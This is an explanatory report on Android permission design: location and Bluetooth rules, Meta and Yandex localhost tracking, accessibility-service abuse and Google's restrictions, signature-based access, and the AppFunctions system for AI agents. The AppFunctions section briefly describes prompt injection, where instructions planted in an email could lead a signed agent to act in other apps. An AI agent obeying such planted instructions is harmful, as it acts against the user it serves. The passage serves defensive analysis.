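In Android 6, Google began to require the location permission for Bluetooth scanning. Shops and museums install small transmitters, called beacons, at known positions, so an app that detects one can work out where the phone is. The concern was sound, but the rule also gave location data to apps that needed only to find a headset or a fitness band. For Ridgeline to find the hiker's heart-rate strap, the hiker had to approve location access, which also let the app read the phone's GPS position.

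Android apps used to need the location permission to scan for Bluetooth devices. Google corrected this in Android 12, in 2021, by giving Bluetooth scanning its own permission in a group called Nearby devices. If a developer declares that an app won't use the scan results to work out location, the app doesn't need the location permission, and Android leaves some beacons out of the results.

The change applies to apps that target Android 12 or later, and part of it made permissions stricter. Connecting to an already paired Bluetooth device used to need only a normal permission, but now it also needs the user's approval.

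### How Meta and Yandex linked browsing to identities

On 3 June 2025, researchers disclosed that Meta and the Russian company Yandex had been using their Android apps to identify people browsing the web. Both companies supply tracking code that other businesses put on their websites. *Bridges to Self* (Vlummens, Girish and colleagues, 2026) explains that when someone opened such a site in a phone's browser, the code contacted the company's app on the same phone through localhost, an address that a device uses to connect to itself.

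Meta's code passed a browser cookie to the Facebook or Instagram app, which sent it on to Meta. Meta could then match website visits to the account logged in to the app. Yandex's app instead gave identifiers for the phone to the code on the website. Clearing cookies, browsing in private mode or using a VPN didn't prevent the match.

The researchers crawled the 100,000 most popular sites from the United States and found about 17,000 that tried to make this kind of connection by Meta's method. In a follow-up crawl, Meta's code did so on roughly three quarters of the affected sites even though the visitor had not accepted cookies. Yandex had used the technique since February 2017 and Meta since September 2024. Both stopped on the day of the disclosure.

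Neither Meta nor Yandex needed a permission that Android classes as "dangerous", because Android's internet permission also covered connections within the phone. Yandex's apps also waited about three days before listening for connections from websites, so app tests, which usually last minutes or hours, would probably have missed it.

### Did the local network permission come from this disclosure?

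Android 17's local network permission looks like a response to the scandal. Google even gives covert tracking as a reason for it. The dates point the other way:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| End of January 2025 | The researchers discover the tracking |
| March 2025 | They privately tell Google's Android and Chrome teams |
| 13 March 2025 | Google lets developers test local network protection |
| 3 June 2025 | The researchers publish, and Meta and Yandex stop |
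| October 2025 | Chrome starts asking before a website makes local connections |
| February 2026 | The permission appears in a test version of Android 17 |

*The Third Beta of Android 16* (McCullough, 2025) describes the protection as planned for a future major release, so the plan was public almost 12 weeks before the disclosure. It's harder to rule out influence from the private report, because the researchers give only the month of that report. But outside developers could already test the feature, so it had probably been in development for longer than a few days. Apple had also required a similar approval since iOS 14 in 2020.

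More importantly, the permission controls connections to other devices on the same network, such as printers and televisions, which can help a company recognise a household or infer where it is. Meta and Yandex instead used connections that never left the phone. Vlummens and colleagues argue that platforms should control the two kinds of connection separately, partly because a single prompt for both would confuse people.

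Google considered a rule for connections between apps on the same phone. CommonsWare's *Random Musings on the Android 17 Beta 1* (2026) reported signs of one in February. By March, Google was documenting a permission that both apps would have to declare before one could contact the other. The system would have granted it at installation without asking the user, so Facebook's app could have declared it, and a browser might have done the same to keep other features working.

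By June, Google listed only a narrower change, which blocks these connections between a phone's personal profile and its work profile, the separate area for an employer's apps and data. Google's current list of changes for apps that target Android 17 doesn't include the broader permission either. The research more plausibly led to the narrower change, since the researchers had reported that leak between profiles in June 2025. The change applies to every app on Android 17, but Bayton, a site about managing Android devices, notes that connections within one profile still work.

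For those, users depend mainly on their browsers. As of January 2026, Chrome's new prompt covered ordinary web requests, which Yandex had used. By default, it did not yet cover the video-call technology that Meta had used, though Chrome's engineers had restricted Meta's method separately. The researchers found other routes around the prompt but saw no sign that anyone was exploiting them.

### What Android 17 requires

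Only apps that target Android 17 have to request the new local network permission, and they can avoid requesting it by using the system's device list. Google's *Local network permission* explains that an app with an older target gets the permission automatically if it has internet access, and keeps it until the developer raises the target.

Even a newer app won't always show a prompt, because Google put the local network permission in the Nearby devices group, which already held the Bluetooth permissions. If the hiker has let Ridgeline connect to a heart-rate strap, Ridgeline can get local network access without another prompt. Few people who approve a heart-rate strap would expect the app to gain access to their television too. If the user has previously refused the group, Google also gives apps further chances to ask.

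### Which changes reached people fastest?

A permission change that applies to every app takes effect as soon as the phone has the new operating system. Apple made such a change for contacts, and Google made one for the IMEI. These changes can break older apps, so both companies made the data look empty instead of blocking the apps outright.

Splitting a permission is easier for developers, and its value to users depends on what happens to older apps. Users could limit an old app's background location access immediately, but an old app keeps its local network access until both the phone and the app are updated, and the developer controls the app update. Bayton expects the Play store to require new submissions to target Android 17 from mid-2027, about a year after its release.

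Google's store rule on texts and call logs didn't require an update to the phone's operating system. When a developer removed the permission from an app, the change also reached people with old phones, who are the least likely to get operating system updates, as long as they installed the new version of the app. But the rule also made Google the judge of which uses were legitimate, and its early list of exceptions was too short.

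### Who prompted the changes, and how long did they take?

The waits below start from different kinds of event, so they are only roughly comparable:

| Change | Earlier event | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts prompt on iOS | Thampi's blog post, 2012 | 7 months |
| Store rule on call logs and texts | Reports about Facebook, 2018 | 1 year |
| IMEI closed to ordinary apps | Research on apps sending it, 2010 | 9 years |
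| Separate background location | Apple's "while using" access, 2014 | 5 years |
| Approval for notifications | Apple's requirement, 2009 | 13 years |
| Separate Bluetooth permission | Google's own location rule, 2015 | 6 years |
| Local network permission | Apple's requirement, 2020 | 6 years |

The two fastest changes followed press reports that named a well-known company and described something readers could picture, such as an app copying their address book. Research alone led to slower changes, although it often supplied the evidence. Apple had shown years earlier that an approval step could work for background location, notifications and the local network, but this doesn't prove Google copied it.

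Regulators and lawmakers played a smaller part in these cases. The letter from Congress added to the pressure on Apple, but Apple announced its change the same day and may have already decided on it. The FTC punished Path through a settlement, which didn't change what other apps could do.

Publicity also ended the Meta and Yandex tracking, before any Android permission had changed. By then Yandex had been doing it for more than eight years and Meta for about nine months. Website developers had asked on Meta's forum about the strange connections in September 2024, and nobody from the company answered.

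## How does Android guard its most powerful capabilities?

Android lets users grant its most powerful capabilities only through a settings page, where they turn on a switch for the app. Google calls this special app access, and Ridgeline's floating direction arrow needed it. The extra steps make accidental approval less likely, but criminals have persuaded people to complete them. Since 2022 Google has added further restrictions, several of which also affect legitimate apps.

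### What special app access covers

Only Google and phone makers can define special permissions, according to Google. These are some of the most important kinds of access:

| Access | What the app can do | Typical honest use |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing over other apps | Put its own content on top of another app's screen | Floating music controls |
| All files | Read and change most files in shared storage | File manager |
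| Installing apps | Start the installation of other apps | Web browser |
| Reading notifications | See notifications from other apps | Smartwatch app |
| Usage history | See which apps the person uses, and how often | Screen-time tracker |

Samsung Knox's *Grant special permissions for an app*, a guide for companies that manage employees' phones, also lists changing system settings and setting exact alarms. An exact alarm reveals nothing about the user, but it can wake the phone and drain the battery, so special app access covers more than privacy risks.

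Google deliberately made Android's most powerful capabilities hard to grant so that users have to understand the request. Users often approve ordinary permission prompts even when the request surprises them, and mistakenly granting one of these capabilities can do more harm. For example, an app that can read notifications may see private messages and login codes from many other apps.

Google's *Request special permissions* describes how an app asks users to grant a permission in the settings. Suppose a mail app lets people schedule an email for exactly nine o'clock. The developer declares the exact alarm permission in the manifest, and the app checks whether it has the permission only when the user schedules an email. If it doesn't, the app shows its own screen, which explains why it needs the permission and how to grant it, and lets the user decline.

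When the user continues, Android pauses the app and opens the settings page for exact alarms. The user can turn on the switch there and return to the app, which checks the setting again. If the switch is still off, the app can set a less precise alarm, and the email may go out a little late.

Android never shows a pop-up with an Allow button during this process. But the app can open the right settings page, so the user doesn't have to find it and may need only a few taps.

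### Accessibility services

Accessibility services help people with disabilities use a phone. For example, a screen reader speaks the text on the screen, and a voice control app presses buttons for someone who can't use their hands. Such a service needs to read what other apps display and to tap and scroll for the user.

The user turns on an app's service in the accessibility settings and then confirms a warning. This resembles special app access, but the mechanism is different. With a special permission, the system checks whether the app may have what it requests. An accessibility app instead contains a service that Android connects to only if the user has turned it on. As with autofill, a signature permission (`BIND_ACCESSIBILITY_SERVICE`) keeps other apps from connecting to the service. Notification access works in much the same way, although its switch is on the special app access page.

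An app with accessibility access can also gain other permissions. It can press buttons for the user, including Allow in its own permission prompts.

### Cloak and Dagger

A permission prompt protects people only if they can see what they are approving and make the choice themselves. An app can hide the real question with an overlay, which is content drawn over another app, and use an accessibility service to answer it for the user. Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues (2017) showed in *Cloak and Dagger* that an app with both capabilities could take almost complete control of a phone without the user noticing. They argue that users would quickly discover an attack that used only one.

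At the time, the Play store automatically granted the overlay permission to the apps it installed, although Android normally required the user to turn it on. The researchers believed Google did this deliberately, because apps with hundreds of millions of users, such as Facebook and Uber, requested the permission. A malicious app from the store therefore needed only accessibility access, and could use overlays to disguise the settings screens while the user turned on that access.

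The researchers tested this on 20 people, who thought they were following a short tutorial. Each person used the app once with the attack and once without it, in random order. Nobody suspected anything, even though the app had gained accessibility access and installed a second app with every permission. In another part of the experiment, the app stole the password to a test Facebook account. Two people noticed graphical glitches there, but neither realised they were under attack.

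After the researchers revealed that the app was malicious, the participants still couldn't work out what it had done. Only two knew what the overlay permission allowed, and five could correctly describe accessibility services. Because the sample was only 20 people, up to about one in seven people might still notice such an attack. But these participants could compare the attack with a normal run, which a real victim couldn't do.

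Google acknowledged the problems but had no comprehensive fix when the paper was published, because most of them came from Android's design. Fratantonio and colleagues proposed letting developers mark sensitive buttons and text fields, which Android would then protect from overlays and from taps by accessibility services. Google later added a marking that provides some of this protection by letting developers stop potentially malicious apps from reading or operating sensitive parts of the screen through accessibility access.

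### Malware that talks people through the settings

Criminals can persuade people to change a setting without disguising it. According to The Hacker News' *Android 17 Advanced Protection Locks Accessibility Services to Verified Accessibility Tools* (2026), banking malware tricks people into turning on its accessibility service. It can then transfer money from their banking apps, record what they type, place fake login screens over real ones and grant itself further permissions.

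Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2025* (2025) reports that phone scammers often try to get people to change security settings or give an app more power. Making users go to settings to grant a permission depends on them stopping to think when they reach an unfamiliar switch. A victim who believes their bank is calling may not stop, because the scammer is telling them which switch to press and why.

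### Restricted settings

Android 13, released in 2022, made it harder to turn on accessibility services and notification access for apps from outside an app store. According to Android Authority's *Android 15 cracks down on sideloaded apps even harder to protect users* (2024), the restriction exempts apps installed through the method Google designed for app stores, which stores normally use. It covers apps that users install from a browser, a messaging app or a file manager.

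Users can lift the restriction for a particular app by opening its page in the settings, choosing "Allow restricted settings" from a menu and following the instructions. Google recommends this only if they trust the developer. A scammer who can talk someone through turning on one switch can try to talk them through these steps as well.

Malware could also get around the rule by using the installation method meant for app stores. Kaspersky's *Restricted Settings in Android 13 and 14* predicted that the restrictions would stop only old malware. Google designed a stricter check that also considers whether the app doing the installing is trusted, and Android Authority expected this check to close the loophole. As of September 2024, Google didn't appear to have started using it.

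Android 15 extended restricted settings to drawing over other apps, usage history and device administration, which lets an app lock or wipe the phone. The restrictions also cover access to text messages and the roles of default phone and text-message app. Phone makers must turn the restrictions on by default but must let users lift them for individual apps.

The same release hid one-time login codes from most apps that have notification access. This protects the codes even if a thief has already talked the user into granting that access. Google (2024) made exceptions for a few types of app, such as those that accompany a watch.

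None of these changes has ended the abuse. In October 2026, four years after Android 13, a Google product manager still described accessibility access as a primary route for fraud (Lee, 2026, *6 ways Advanced Protection on Android keeps you safe*). Restricted settings may still have helped, since many phones run older versions of Android and nobody has published a count of the attacks the settings prevented.

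### Play store declarations and phone calls

The Play store also requires developers to declare to Google when an app needs access to all files. They must declare the use of accessibility services if the app isn't mainly for people with disabilities, and the app must explain this use to users and get their consent. Google warns developers that special permissions suit only specific uses and can have policy implications.

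The declarations give Google a stated purpose to check, but they don't apply to apps from outside the store. Dangerous apps have also passed review. In 2017, Fratantonio and colleagues found it straightforward to get the store to accept a test app that required both overlays and accessibility access.

In 2025, Google introduced a restriction aimed at live coaching. During a phone call with someone who isn't in the user's contacts, Android blocks the user from granting accessibility access, installing an app from a new outside source, or turning off Play Protect, Google's malware scanner. In December 2026, Google extended the restriction to Developer options, a settings menu for programmers (Sharma, 2026, in *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates*).

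This interrupts the scam when the victim is under the most pressure, and it causes other people little inconvenience, since few need to change these settings while talking to a stranger. But a scammer can still send written instructions or tell the victim to hang up first.

Google plans a longer delay for 2027, when people will have to wait 24 hours to install an unverified app from outside a store, according to Bonggolto (2026), in *Android's sideloading freedom is about to get a lot more complicated worldwide*. The wait would give scam victims time to call their real bank, but it would also delay everyone with a good reason to install such an app.

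### Advanced Protection

Advanced Protection, introduced with Android 16 in 2025, is a single setting that turns on Android's strongest defences. Google designed it mainly for people at unusual risk, such as journalists and elected officials, but anyone can use it. Among other things, it blocks apps from unknown sources and keeps Play Protect on.

In Android 17, the mode also limits accessibility services to apps that Google has verified as accessibility tools. ThaiCERT's *Android 17 Enhances Security by Restricting Accessibility API Access* (2026) gives screen readers, voice control and braille apps as examples. Google tested the restriction in March 2026, and by October it was available on Android 17 phones. Unlike restricted settings, this restriction also applies to Play Store apps.

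It is a much stronger barrier than another warning, because a user can't approve an excluded app while the mode is on. But the mode is optional, and many of the people banking scammers target have probably never heard of it. A scammer could also ask someone who uses it to turn it off.

### The warnings of 2026

*What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) also announced new warnings about accessibility abuse. One, which Google was rolling out at the time, alerts users when an app keeps showing barely perceptible content that could trick them into an unintended action. For the second half of the year, Google planned a broader system in Android 17 that would look for suspicious behaviour as it happened, including abuse of accessibility access. These warnings appear after the user has given an app access, so they can be based on what the app actually does.

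The new warning described in a separate July report, *Android's most powerful app permission* (Vargas, 2026), appears to concern a different feature that would let AI assistants and other "trusted" apps read and operate the screen while the phone is locked. The report's headline, however, said that the permission itself could soon come with "a much scarier warning".

TuttoAndroid's *Android 17 QPR2 nasconde indizi su nuove capacità degli agenti IA* (2026) quotes the text from a test version of Android 17's December update. The user would have to enter a PIN to pair such an app with the phone. The feature was unfinished in July, and text in a test version doesn't show that Google has released it. It also doesn't change the warning for accessibility services.

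### What the restrictions cost

Restricted settings have blocked legitimate apps. Gadgetbridge, which connects watches and fitness bands to a phone, needs notification access to show messages on the user's wrist. In *Installed apps cannot access notifications and Accessibility APIs on Android 13+*, a user reports that the switch for this access was greyed out for the copy from F-Droid, an independent app store, until they ran a command from a computer. A version from the Play Store did not have this problem.

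Rival stores are exempt from the restrictions if they use the right installation method, as Android Authority pointed out in response to suspicions that Google was protecting its own store. The Gadgetbridge case shows that this exemption didn't reliably cover every independent store. After Android 15 widened the restrictions, the ad blocker AdGuard published instructions for users whose firewall, which needs access to usage history, had stopped working properly (AdGuard's *Problems caused by extending restricted settings*).

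People with disabilities can face the same obstacle. Google acknowledges on its help page that an app designed for them may ask them to allow restricted settings. Someone who can't easily use the screen without that app has to get through several extra screens, or find a helper, before the app can help them.

Advanced Protection lets recognised accessibility tools use Android's accessibility services but blocks many other apps from doing so. Of the 4,455 top apps that Fratantonio and colleagues examined in 2017, 24 used these services, and none was purely for people with disabilities. Most were security apps, such as password managers. heise online's *Android 17* names the password manager Bitwarden, which uses accessibility services to find the boxes in login forms. Android's autofill service offers password managers a narrower alternative, though it doesn't work in every app.

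Automation apps have a harder problem because their whole purpose may be to operate other apps. *Android 17 Beta 2 adds a powerful new safeguard* (2026), an Android Authority article, warned that automation tools, launchers and customisation apps would lose functions under Advanced Protection.

In December 2026, Google began letting users pause Advanced Protection for three hours, after which it turns itself back on. The update is rolling out to Android 17 phones (Lee and Farafonova, 2026, in *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android*). Previously, installing a single outside app could mean turning the mode off and remembering to turn it on again (Keverenge, 2026, in *Android 17 now lets you customize Advanced Protection and pause it*).

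Google also made some protections optional, including the one for USB connections, but it didn't list the accessibility restriction among them. A three-hour pause is little help to someone who needs an automation app all day. A journalist who relies on such an app because of limited hand movement may have to choose between it and the rest of Advanced Protection.

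## When does access depend on who signed the code?

Android decides whether to grant signature permissions and several related ones based on where an app came from, without asking the user. This treats an app's origin as evidence of how it will behave, which can be badly misleading, as preinstalled software has shown.

### How a phone compares signatures

An Android developer signs apps with a pair of linked keys. The developer keeps the private key secret and puts the public key in a certificate that accompanies every app. To sign an app, the developer's software computes a short digest of the app's contents and processes that digest with the private key. The phone checks the result with the public key. If somebody has altered the app after it was signed, the check fails and the phone won't install it.

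Android lets developers make their own certificates and write any company name in them, whereas a web certificate comes from an authority that has checked who controls the site. Matching certificates on two Android apps therefore show only that the same key signed both. Android accepts an update if its certificate matches that of the installed version, or if the old key has approved a replacement. Signature permissions depend on a similar match between the certificates of the app requesting the permission and the app that defined it.

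Suppose Ridgeline's developer protects the hiker's saved routes with a signature permission, then publishes a second app for planning hikes. When the hiker installs the planner, Android finds that both apps are signed with the same certificate and lets the planner read the routes. A copycat with the same name and icon can't read them, because its maker doesn't have the developer's private key. Android doesn't prompt the hiker in either case.

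Android's built-in permissions work the same way. A core package called `android` defines them, and the phone's manufacturer signs that package with its platform certificate. Any other app signed with the same certificate qualifies for every built-in signature permission.

### Privileged apps, roles and listed certificates

Some of the apps that come with a phone are from other companies, such as mobile operators, and don't have the platform signature. A manufacturer can make one of these a privileged app by putting it in a protected folder of the system image. An older version of Google's compatibility rules required only that the app be in the right folder. Newer rules, in Unplugged's copy titled *Permissions*, also require an allowlist of the privileged permissions each app may have. Since Android 9, a phone won't start if a privileged app requests such a permission and the manufacturer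 has neither allowed nor denied it.

The allowlist stops an app from gaining permissions that nobody at the manufacturer considered. But the manufacturer writes the list, so it does not stop the manufacturer from deliberately giving an app access.

Roles can give the user more control over access. For example, Google's permission reference includes `EXECUTE_APP_ACTION`, which lets an assistant perform actions inside other apps. Only the assistant the user has selected receives this permission. Other roles are for specialised software, such as apps that lock a phone bought on credit.

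Android 15 hides login codes in notifications from most apps. One way for an app to get permission to see these and other sensitive notifications is through the `knownSigner` flag, which grants the permission to apps signed with a listed certificate. A listed company can get the permission without preinstalling its app, but whoever maintains the list still chooses the companies.

### What came preinstalled

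*An Analysis of Pre-installed Android Software* (Gamba, Rashed and colleagues, 2020) tested how trustworthy preinstalled software was. The researchers collected 82,501 app files from 2,748 volunteers, who ran an app called Firmware Scanner that uploaded the preinstalled files from their phones. The sample covered 1,742 phone models and 214 brands in 130 countries. Only 9% of the apps' package names appeared in the Play store, so most of this software had never been through the store's review.

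Much of the code in the system image came from outside Google and the phone's manufacturer, including from mobile operators, advertising companies and social networks. Some apps and the libraries inside them collected location and device identifiers, and a few also gathered contacts or records of calls and emails. The researchers also found known malware, from families such as Triada and Rootnik, mostly on cheap phones but also on some expensive ones.

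Certificates often didn't reveal who was responsible for an app. Some named only "Android" as the issuer, and some apps carried the debugging certificate that Android's programming tools generate automatically.

The study can't be used to estimate what share of phones had malware, because volunteers aren't a random sample and the researchers looked for examples of malware without measuring how common it was. It does show that software in the system image could still behave badly.

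Łukasz Siewierski, a Google engineer, described in 2019 how the Triada malware had reached some phones' system images. Manufacturers wanted features that Android lacked, such as face unlock, and sent the whole image to an outside company to add them. Google believed that one such company had returned images containing Triada. The manufacturers then shipped these images as their own, and the phones could not distinguish the malware from the rest of the system.

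### The leaked platform certificates

In late 2022, Siewierski disclosed ten malware samples, each signed with a different platform certificate. Reporters traced certificates to Samsung, LG, the chip maker MediaTek and some makers of cheaper devices. Google did not explain publicly how the private keys had leaked.

An app signed with the platform key qualifies for signature permissions and can also ask to run under the same account as the core of the operating system. That account already has access to the user's data. An attacker would still have to get malware signed with the platform key onto the phone, but it could pass as an update to a genuine preinstalled app signed with the same key.

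Google told the affected companies to replace their keys, investigate the leaks and sign fewer apps with platform certificates in future. It added detection for the malware to Play Protect and to the tests it runs on manufacturers' system images. Google also said that manufacturers had taken protective measures and that it had seen no sign of the malware in the Play store.

None of this cancelled the old certificates on phones already in use. Android phones don't consult a central list of withdrawn app certificates. A phone compares platform signatures with the certificate in its own system image. To change the certificate it trusts, the manufacturer has to issue an operating system update, which many older phones no longer receive.

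Samsung said that it had issued security patches since 2016, when it learned of the problem, and that it knew of no incidents. Reporters found that Samsung was still signing apps with the exposed certificate in 2022.

Impostors used the leaked certificates to produce valid signatures. Much of the preinstalled software did come from the companies it appeared to come from, but it still worked against the user. Checking an app's origin is still useful because it keeps powerful functions away from the millions of ordinary apps that don't need them. But it concentrates the risk in the apps that pass, and the user can't refuse those apps' requests.

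### How agents call functions in Android apps

Android already applies this kind of check to AI agents. According to Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, the AppFunctions system lets an app on Android 16 or later offer functions to agents on the same phone, much as an MCP server offers tools. In one of Google's examples, a user asks the agent to add the ingredients for a noodle dish Lisa emailed them about to their shopping list. The agent calls a search function in the email app, picks out the ingredients, and calls a function in the shopping list app to add them.

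Developers declare their apps' functions in files, which Android uses to build an index. An agent searches the index, chooses a function and sends its request through the operating system. A signature permission prevents other apps from connecting to the function service directly. To call functions in another app, the agent needs `EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS` or a related system permission.

Google's engineers have changed which apps can hold `EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS` several times. Fahrezi's *Add AppFunctions related permissions* introduced the permission and tied it to the assistant role. Adesina's *Update the protection level of EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTION permission* opened it to all privileged apps, and MingWei's *Update the protection level of EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission* later proposed another change to its protection level.

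| Version | Protection level | Who can hold the permission |
|---|---|---|
| Fahrezi's original | internal, role | Preinstalled apps with the assistant role |
| Adesina's change | internal, privileged | Privileged apps |
| MingWei's variant, behind a switch | normal | Any app, but calling functions needs more |
| Google's reference, August 2026 | internal, privileged, knownSigner | Privileged apps and apps with listed certificates |

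In MingWei's variant, any app could have held the permission, but it would also have needed a place on the device's allowlist of agents and been subject to the user's approval. The `normal` label would have been almost no guide to how hard the access was to get. Google's published reference doesn't use that level, so this variant doesn't seem to have replaced the stricter one.

Parts of the same design did advance in the code. In the summer of 2025, *Update AppSearch visibility for EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission* (MingWei, 2025) required apps to be on the allowlist to see protected entries in the index, again behind a switch. *Merge "Enable agent allowlist" into main* (Liao) removed the option to turn the allowlist off. Each entry pairs an app's package name with its signing certificate, so an impostor can't qualify by copying the name. Google can update the list remotely. If no remote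 list is available, the phone uses the last valid list it stored or, if there isn't one, the list that came with the phone.

### Can an app refuse a particular agent?

In the original version, an app could refuse calls from the assistant. Android Authority's *Android 16 could give Gemini the power over apps Assistant never got* (2024) identified the Google app as the one in the assistant's role, through which Gemini would be able to act. But an app couldn't refuse callers that held a second permission, `EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS_TRUSTED`, which Android reserved for a system component that had to meet stricter privacy rules. By the time MingWei proposed the `normal` level, the description of `EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS` no longer mentioned refusing callers.

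An app could still try to tell agents apart, because each call included the calling app's name and signing details. Google advised developers not to vary a function's behaviour by caller, then removed the details that made this possible. Since Android 17, according to Google's *android.app.appfunctions*, the name is always blank and the signer is always unknown.

A developer can leave a function out or disable it for everyone, but can't offer it to one agent and withhold it from another. This consistency is convenient for users and stops a large app from favouring its owner's agent, but it also narrows the developer's veto in the three-party agreement that Mayrhofer and colleagues described. For example, a bank that trusts Google's agent but has doubts about another must offer a function to both or to neither.

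### What users can control

Users have gained some control over agents. Myren's *Merge "Add app function access internal service" into main* added a record of whether each agent has access to each app. Access can be granted, denied or "unrequestable", which covers agents missing from the allowlist. Those agents can't get access even if the user wants them to have it.

According to Google's *AppFunctionManager*, an agent gets "always allow" access at installation unless its developer declares that it supports user control while running. Either way, the user can restrict or block access in the settings. Google plans to stop honouring the declaration in a future release, but doesn't specify which behaviour will then become standard. Google's *Class android.app.appfunctions.AppFunctionManager* (2026), dated 28 August, lists the declaration among the additions.

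A few days later, Mehta and AssembleDebug (2026) reported in *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* that a test version of Android 17 had a new Agents page under Privacy controls in the security and privacy settings. According to its description, the page lists "agents that can access info or take actions within apps", but the list was empty on their phone. Google had also announced a record of AI activity and an icon to show when an agent is working in the background, but had not yet released either.

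The finished update came out on 10 November, according to *Android 17 QPR2 is here* (Bonggolto, 2026), but features in a test version don't always reach the public release. A page like this would at least show people which agents can act in their apps. But most users would have to find it first, and with "always allow" as the default, an agent might already have used its access by then.

### What the permission leaves undecided

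`EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS` determines which agents may call functions in other apps, but it doesn't distinguish harmless calls from risky ones. Creating a note and sending a message require the same permission. The access record covers an agent and an app as a whole, so if a user lets an agent into their email app, the record doesn't separate searching old messages from sending new ones.

Another part of the system has to make that distinction, and deciding who should rate individual tools is a separate problem. Google's *The Intelligent OS* describes Gemini as designed to alert users before sensitive tasks such as purchases. That safeguard is part of Gemini, so another approved agent might have a different one.

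The system can also infer less from an agent's origin than from an ordinary app's. An app's code stays the same until the next update, but an agent chooses its actions partly based on what it reads. In the recipe example, the agent takes text from an email and acts on it in another app. If an attacker had planted instructions in Lisa's email, an agent with a valid signature might still follow them.

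### Rival agents

In May 2026, AppFunctions worked with Gemini only in a private preview for trusted testers. By late November, developers could apply to a wider preview, the Connected Apps Platform. Until Google publishes an app's integration, only testers chosen by the app's developer can use it. AndroidGuys' *Google Android Dev Summit Unveils New Tools for AI Agents* (2026) notes that Google gave no date for general availability.

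The wider preview lets more apps offer functions without letting more agents call them. An outside developer's agent can call functions in its own app, but to call those of other apps, it needs a permission that Google says Android grants "only to authorized system assistants". The `knownSigner` flag would let Google grant this permission to a competitor's agent by listing the competitor's certificate, without adding the agent to the system image.

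The Next Web's *The EU is about to tell Google that Gemini cannot have Android* raises the competition concern that Gemini is a feature of the operating system, while ChatGPT and Claude are apps that users download. If only Gemini can act across a user's apps, a rival with a better model can still be less useful. Bruegel (2026) adds that most people carry one phone, so an AI company that can't get full access to it has no other way to reach them.

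Google's stated reasons for limiting access mostly concern quality. In May, Google said it was letting only a limited number of apps and system agents use the whole system so that it could "carefully evaluate the quality of the overall experience". An earlier post described work with a small set of developers in similar terms, and Google also named privacy and security as central to the design. Security is a reasonable ground for moving slowly, since a badly made agent could misuse every app that offers functions. But the same concern applies to Gemini, and it is a better reason to test agents than to choose them by company.

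The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires Google to let other companies' services work with the Android features it controls. Draft measures in the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on measures to ensure interoperability with Google's Android* (2026) aimed to let competing AI services carry out tasks in apps, such as ordering food or sending an email through the user's preferred app. The legally binding final decision of 16 July 2026 covers 11 Android features, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026) describes it as an order to give rivals the same access as Gemini.

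Google will still have some say over which services get access. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) reports that five of the 12 features it counts are restricted to services that pass a certification run by Google, and argues that this gives Google back discretion that the Commission's draft had removed. Certification could examine how an agent behaves, which a signature can't show. It could also become a slower way to keep competitors out, depending on what Google tests and how a rejected company can appeal.

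## What went wrong when apps set the level of their own permissions?

Android lets any developer define a new permission, called a custom permission, and choose its protection level. Some developers chose a level that was too low or didn't choose one. But the most serious failures that researchers found also affected developers who had chosen well, because Android didn't correctly track who had defined a permission and which apps held it.

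### Why an app defines a permission

An app is made of components, such as a screen, a background service or a store of data, and its developer can open any of them to other apps. A custom permission limits which apps may use an open component. Suppose Ridgeline, the invented hiking app, keeps the hiker's saved routes in a data store, and its developer wants other companies' weather apps to read them if the hiker agrees. The manifest could contain this declaration:

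```
<permission
    android:name="com.ridgeline.permission.READ_ROUTES"
    android:label="@string/read_routes_label"
    android:description="@string/read_routes_description"
    android:permissionGroup="android.permission-group.LOCATION"
    android:protectionLevel="dangerous" />
```

The developer then attaches the permission to the data store by name. The label and description point to text that the hiker can read. Android Developers' *Define a custom app permission* sets out Google's convention that the description has two sentences, the second of which warns what could go wrong. The next line puts the permission in the same group as Android's own location permissions, and the last line requires the hiker to approve it.

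Google's guide calls the protection level "required", but if the last line were left out, the permission would default to normal and any app that requested it would get the routes.

A developer who defines a permission is usually protecting their own users' data, so they have more reason to rate the risk honestly than a developer writing a purpose string to gain access. The problems came from carelessness and from the chance that a malicious app would define a permission just to confuse the system.

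### How often was the level too low?

Google recommends the signature level wherever possible. Android Developers warns that the normal and dangerous levels "provide little security", because many users will approve even a dangerous permission.

Three studies counted the levels that developers chose. *Resolving the Predicament of Android Custom Permissions* (Tuncay, Demetriou and colleagues, 2018) examined popular free apps from the Play store. *Android Custom Permissions Demystified* (Li, Diao and colleagues, 2021) and *Custom Permission Misconfigurations in Android* (Li, Diao and Gao, 2024) used much larger samples that included apps from independent stores.

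| Study | Apps | Custom permissions | Signature | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuncay and colleagues | 1,308 | 1,350 | 89% | 3% |
| Li and colleagues | 208,987 | 82,052 | 65% | 32% |
| Li, Diao and Gao | 174,740 | 112,062 | 92% | 7% |

Where the apps came from probably explains part of the variation. In the 2024 study, 4.6% of the Play store apps that defined custom permissions used a level other than signature, compared with 16.4% of the apps from other stores.

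A lower level isn't always a mistake. If Ridgeline shared only a public list of trails, a normal permission would do no harm. The studies counted levels without checking what each permission protected, so they can't show how many apps exposed private data.

Many of the low levels don't seem deliberate. Li, Diao and Gao found 3,424 permissions with no level, which Android therefore treated as normal. Of these, 204 were in apps from one company, Sinyee, which seems to have reused its own template. Google's Android Developers site has a similar slip in sample code meant to show how to fix a different mistake. The code defines two permissions for a data store and sets no level for either.

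About a third of the 486 dangerous custom permissions in the 2024 study also had no description. When the description is missing, the user may see the prompt "Allow app to perform an unknown action?"

### Permissions that the app never defined

A developer can also protect a component with a permission but forget to define the permission. Li, Diao and Gao found this in 12,747 (79%) of the 16,091 apps that used custom permissions to protect components. If no app on the phone defines the permission, no app can hold it, so other apps can't access the component. But another app can gain access by defining the missing permission itself, at a level that is easily granted.

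The 79% figure overstates the danger because another app on the phone may properly define the permission, as Google recommends when several apps share one. In about a third of the 12,747 apps, at least some of the affected components were also closed to other apps.

About 35% of the undefined uses involved a notification service from the phone maker OPPO, which instructed developers to protect components this way. In other cases, developers typed `signature` or `True` in place of the permission's name, and Android treated the word as a name.

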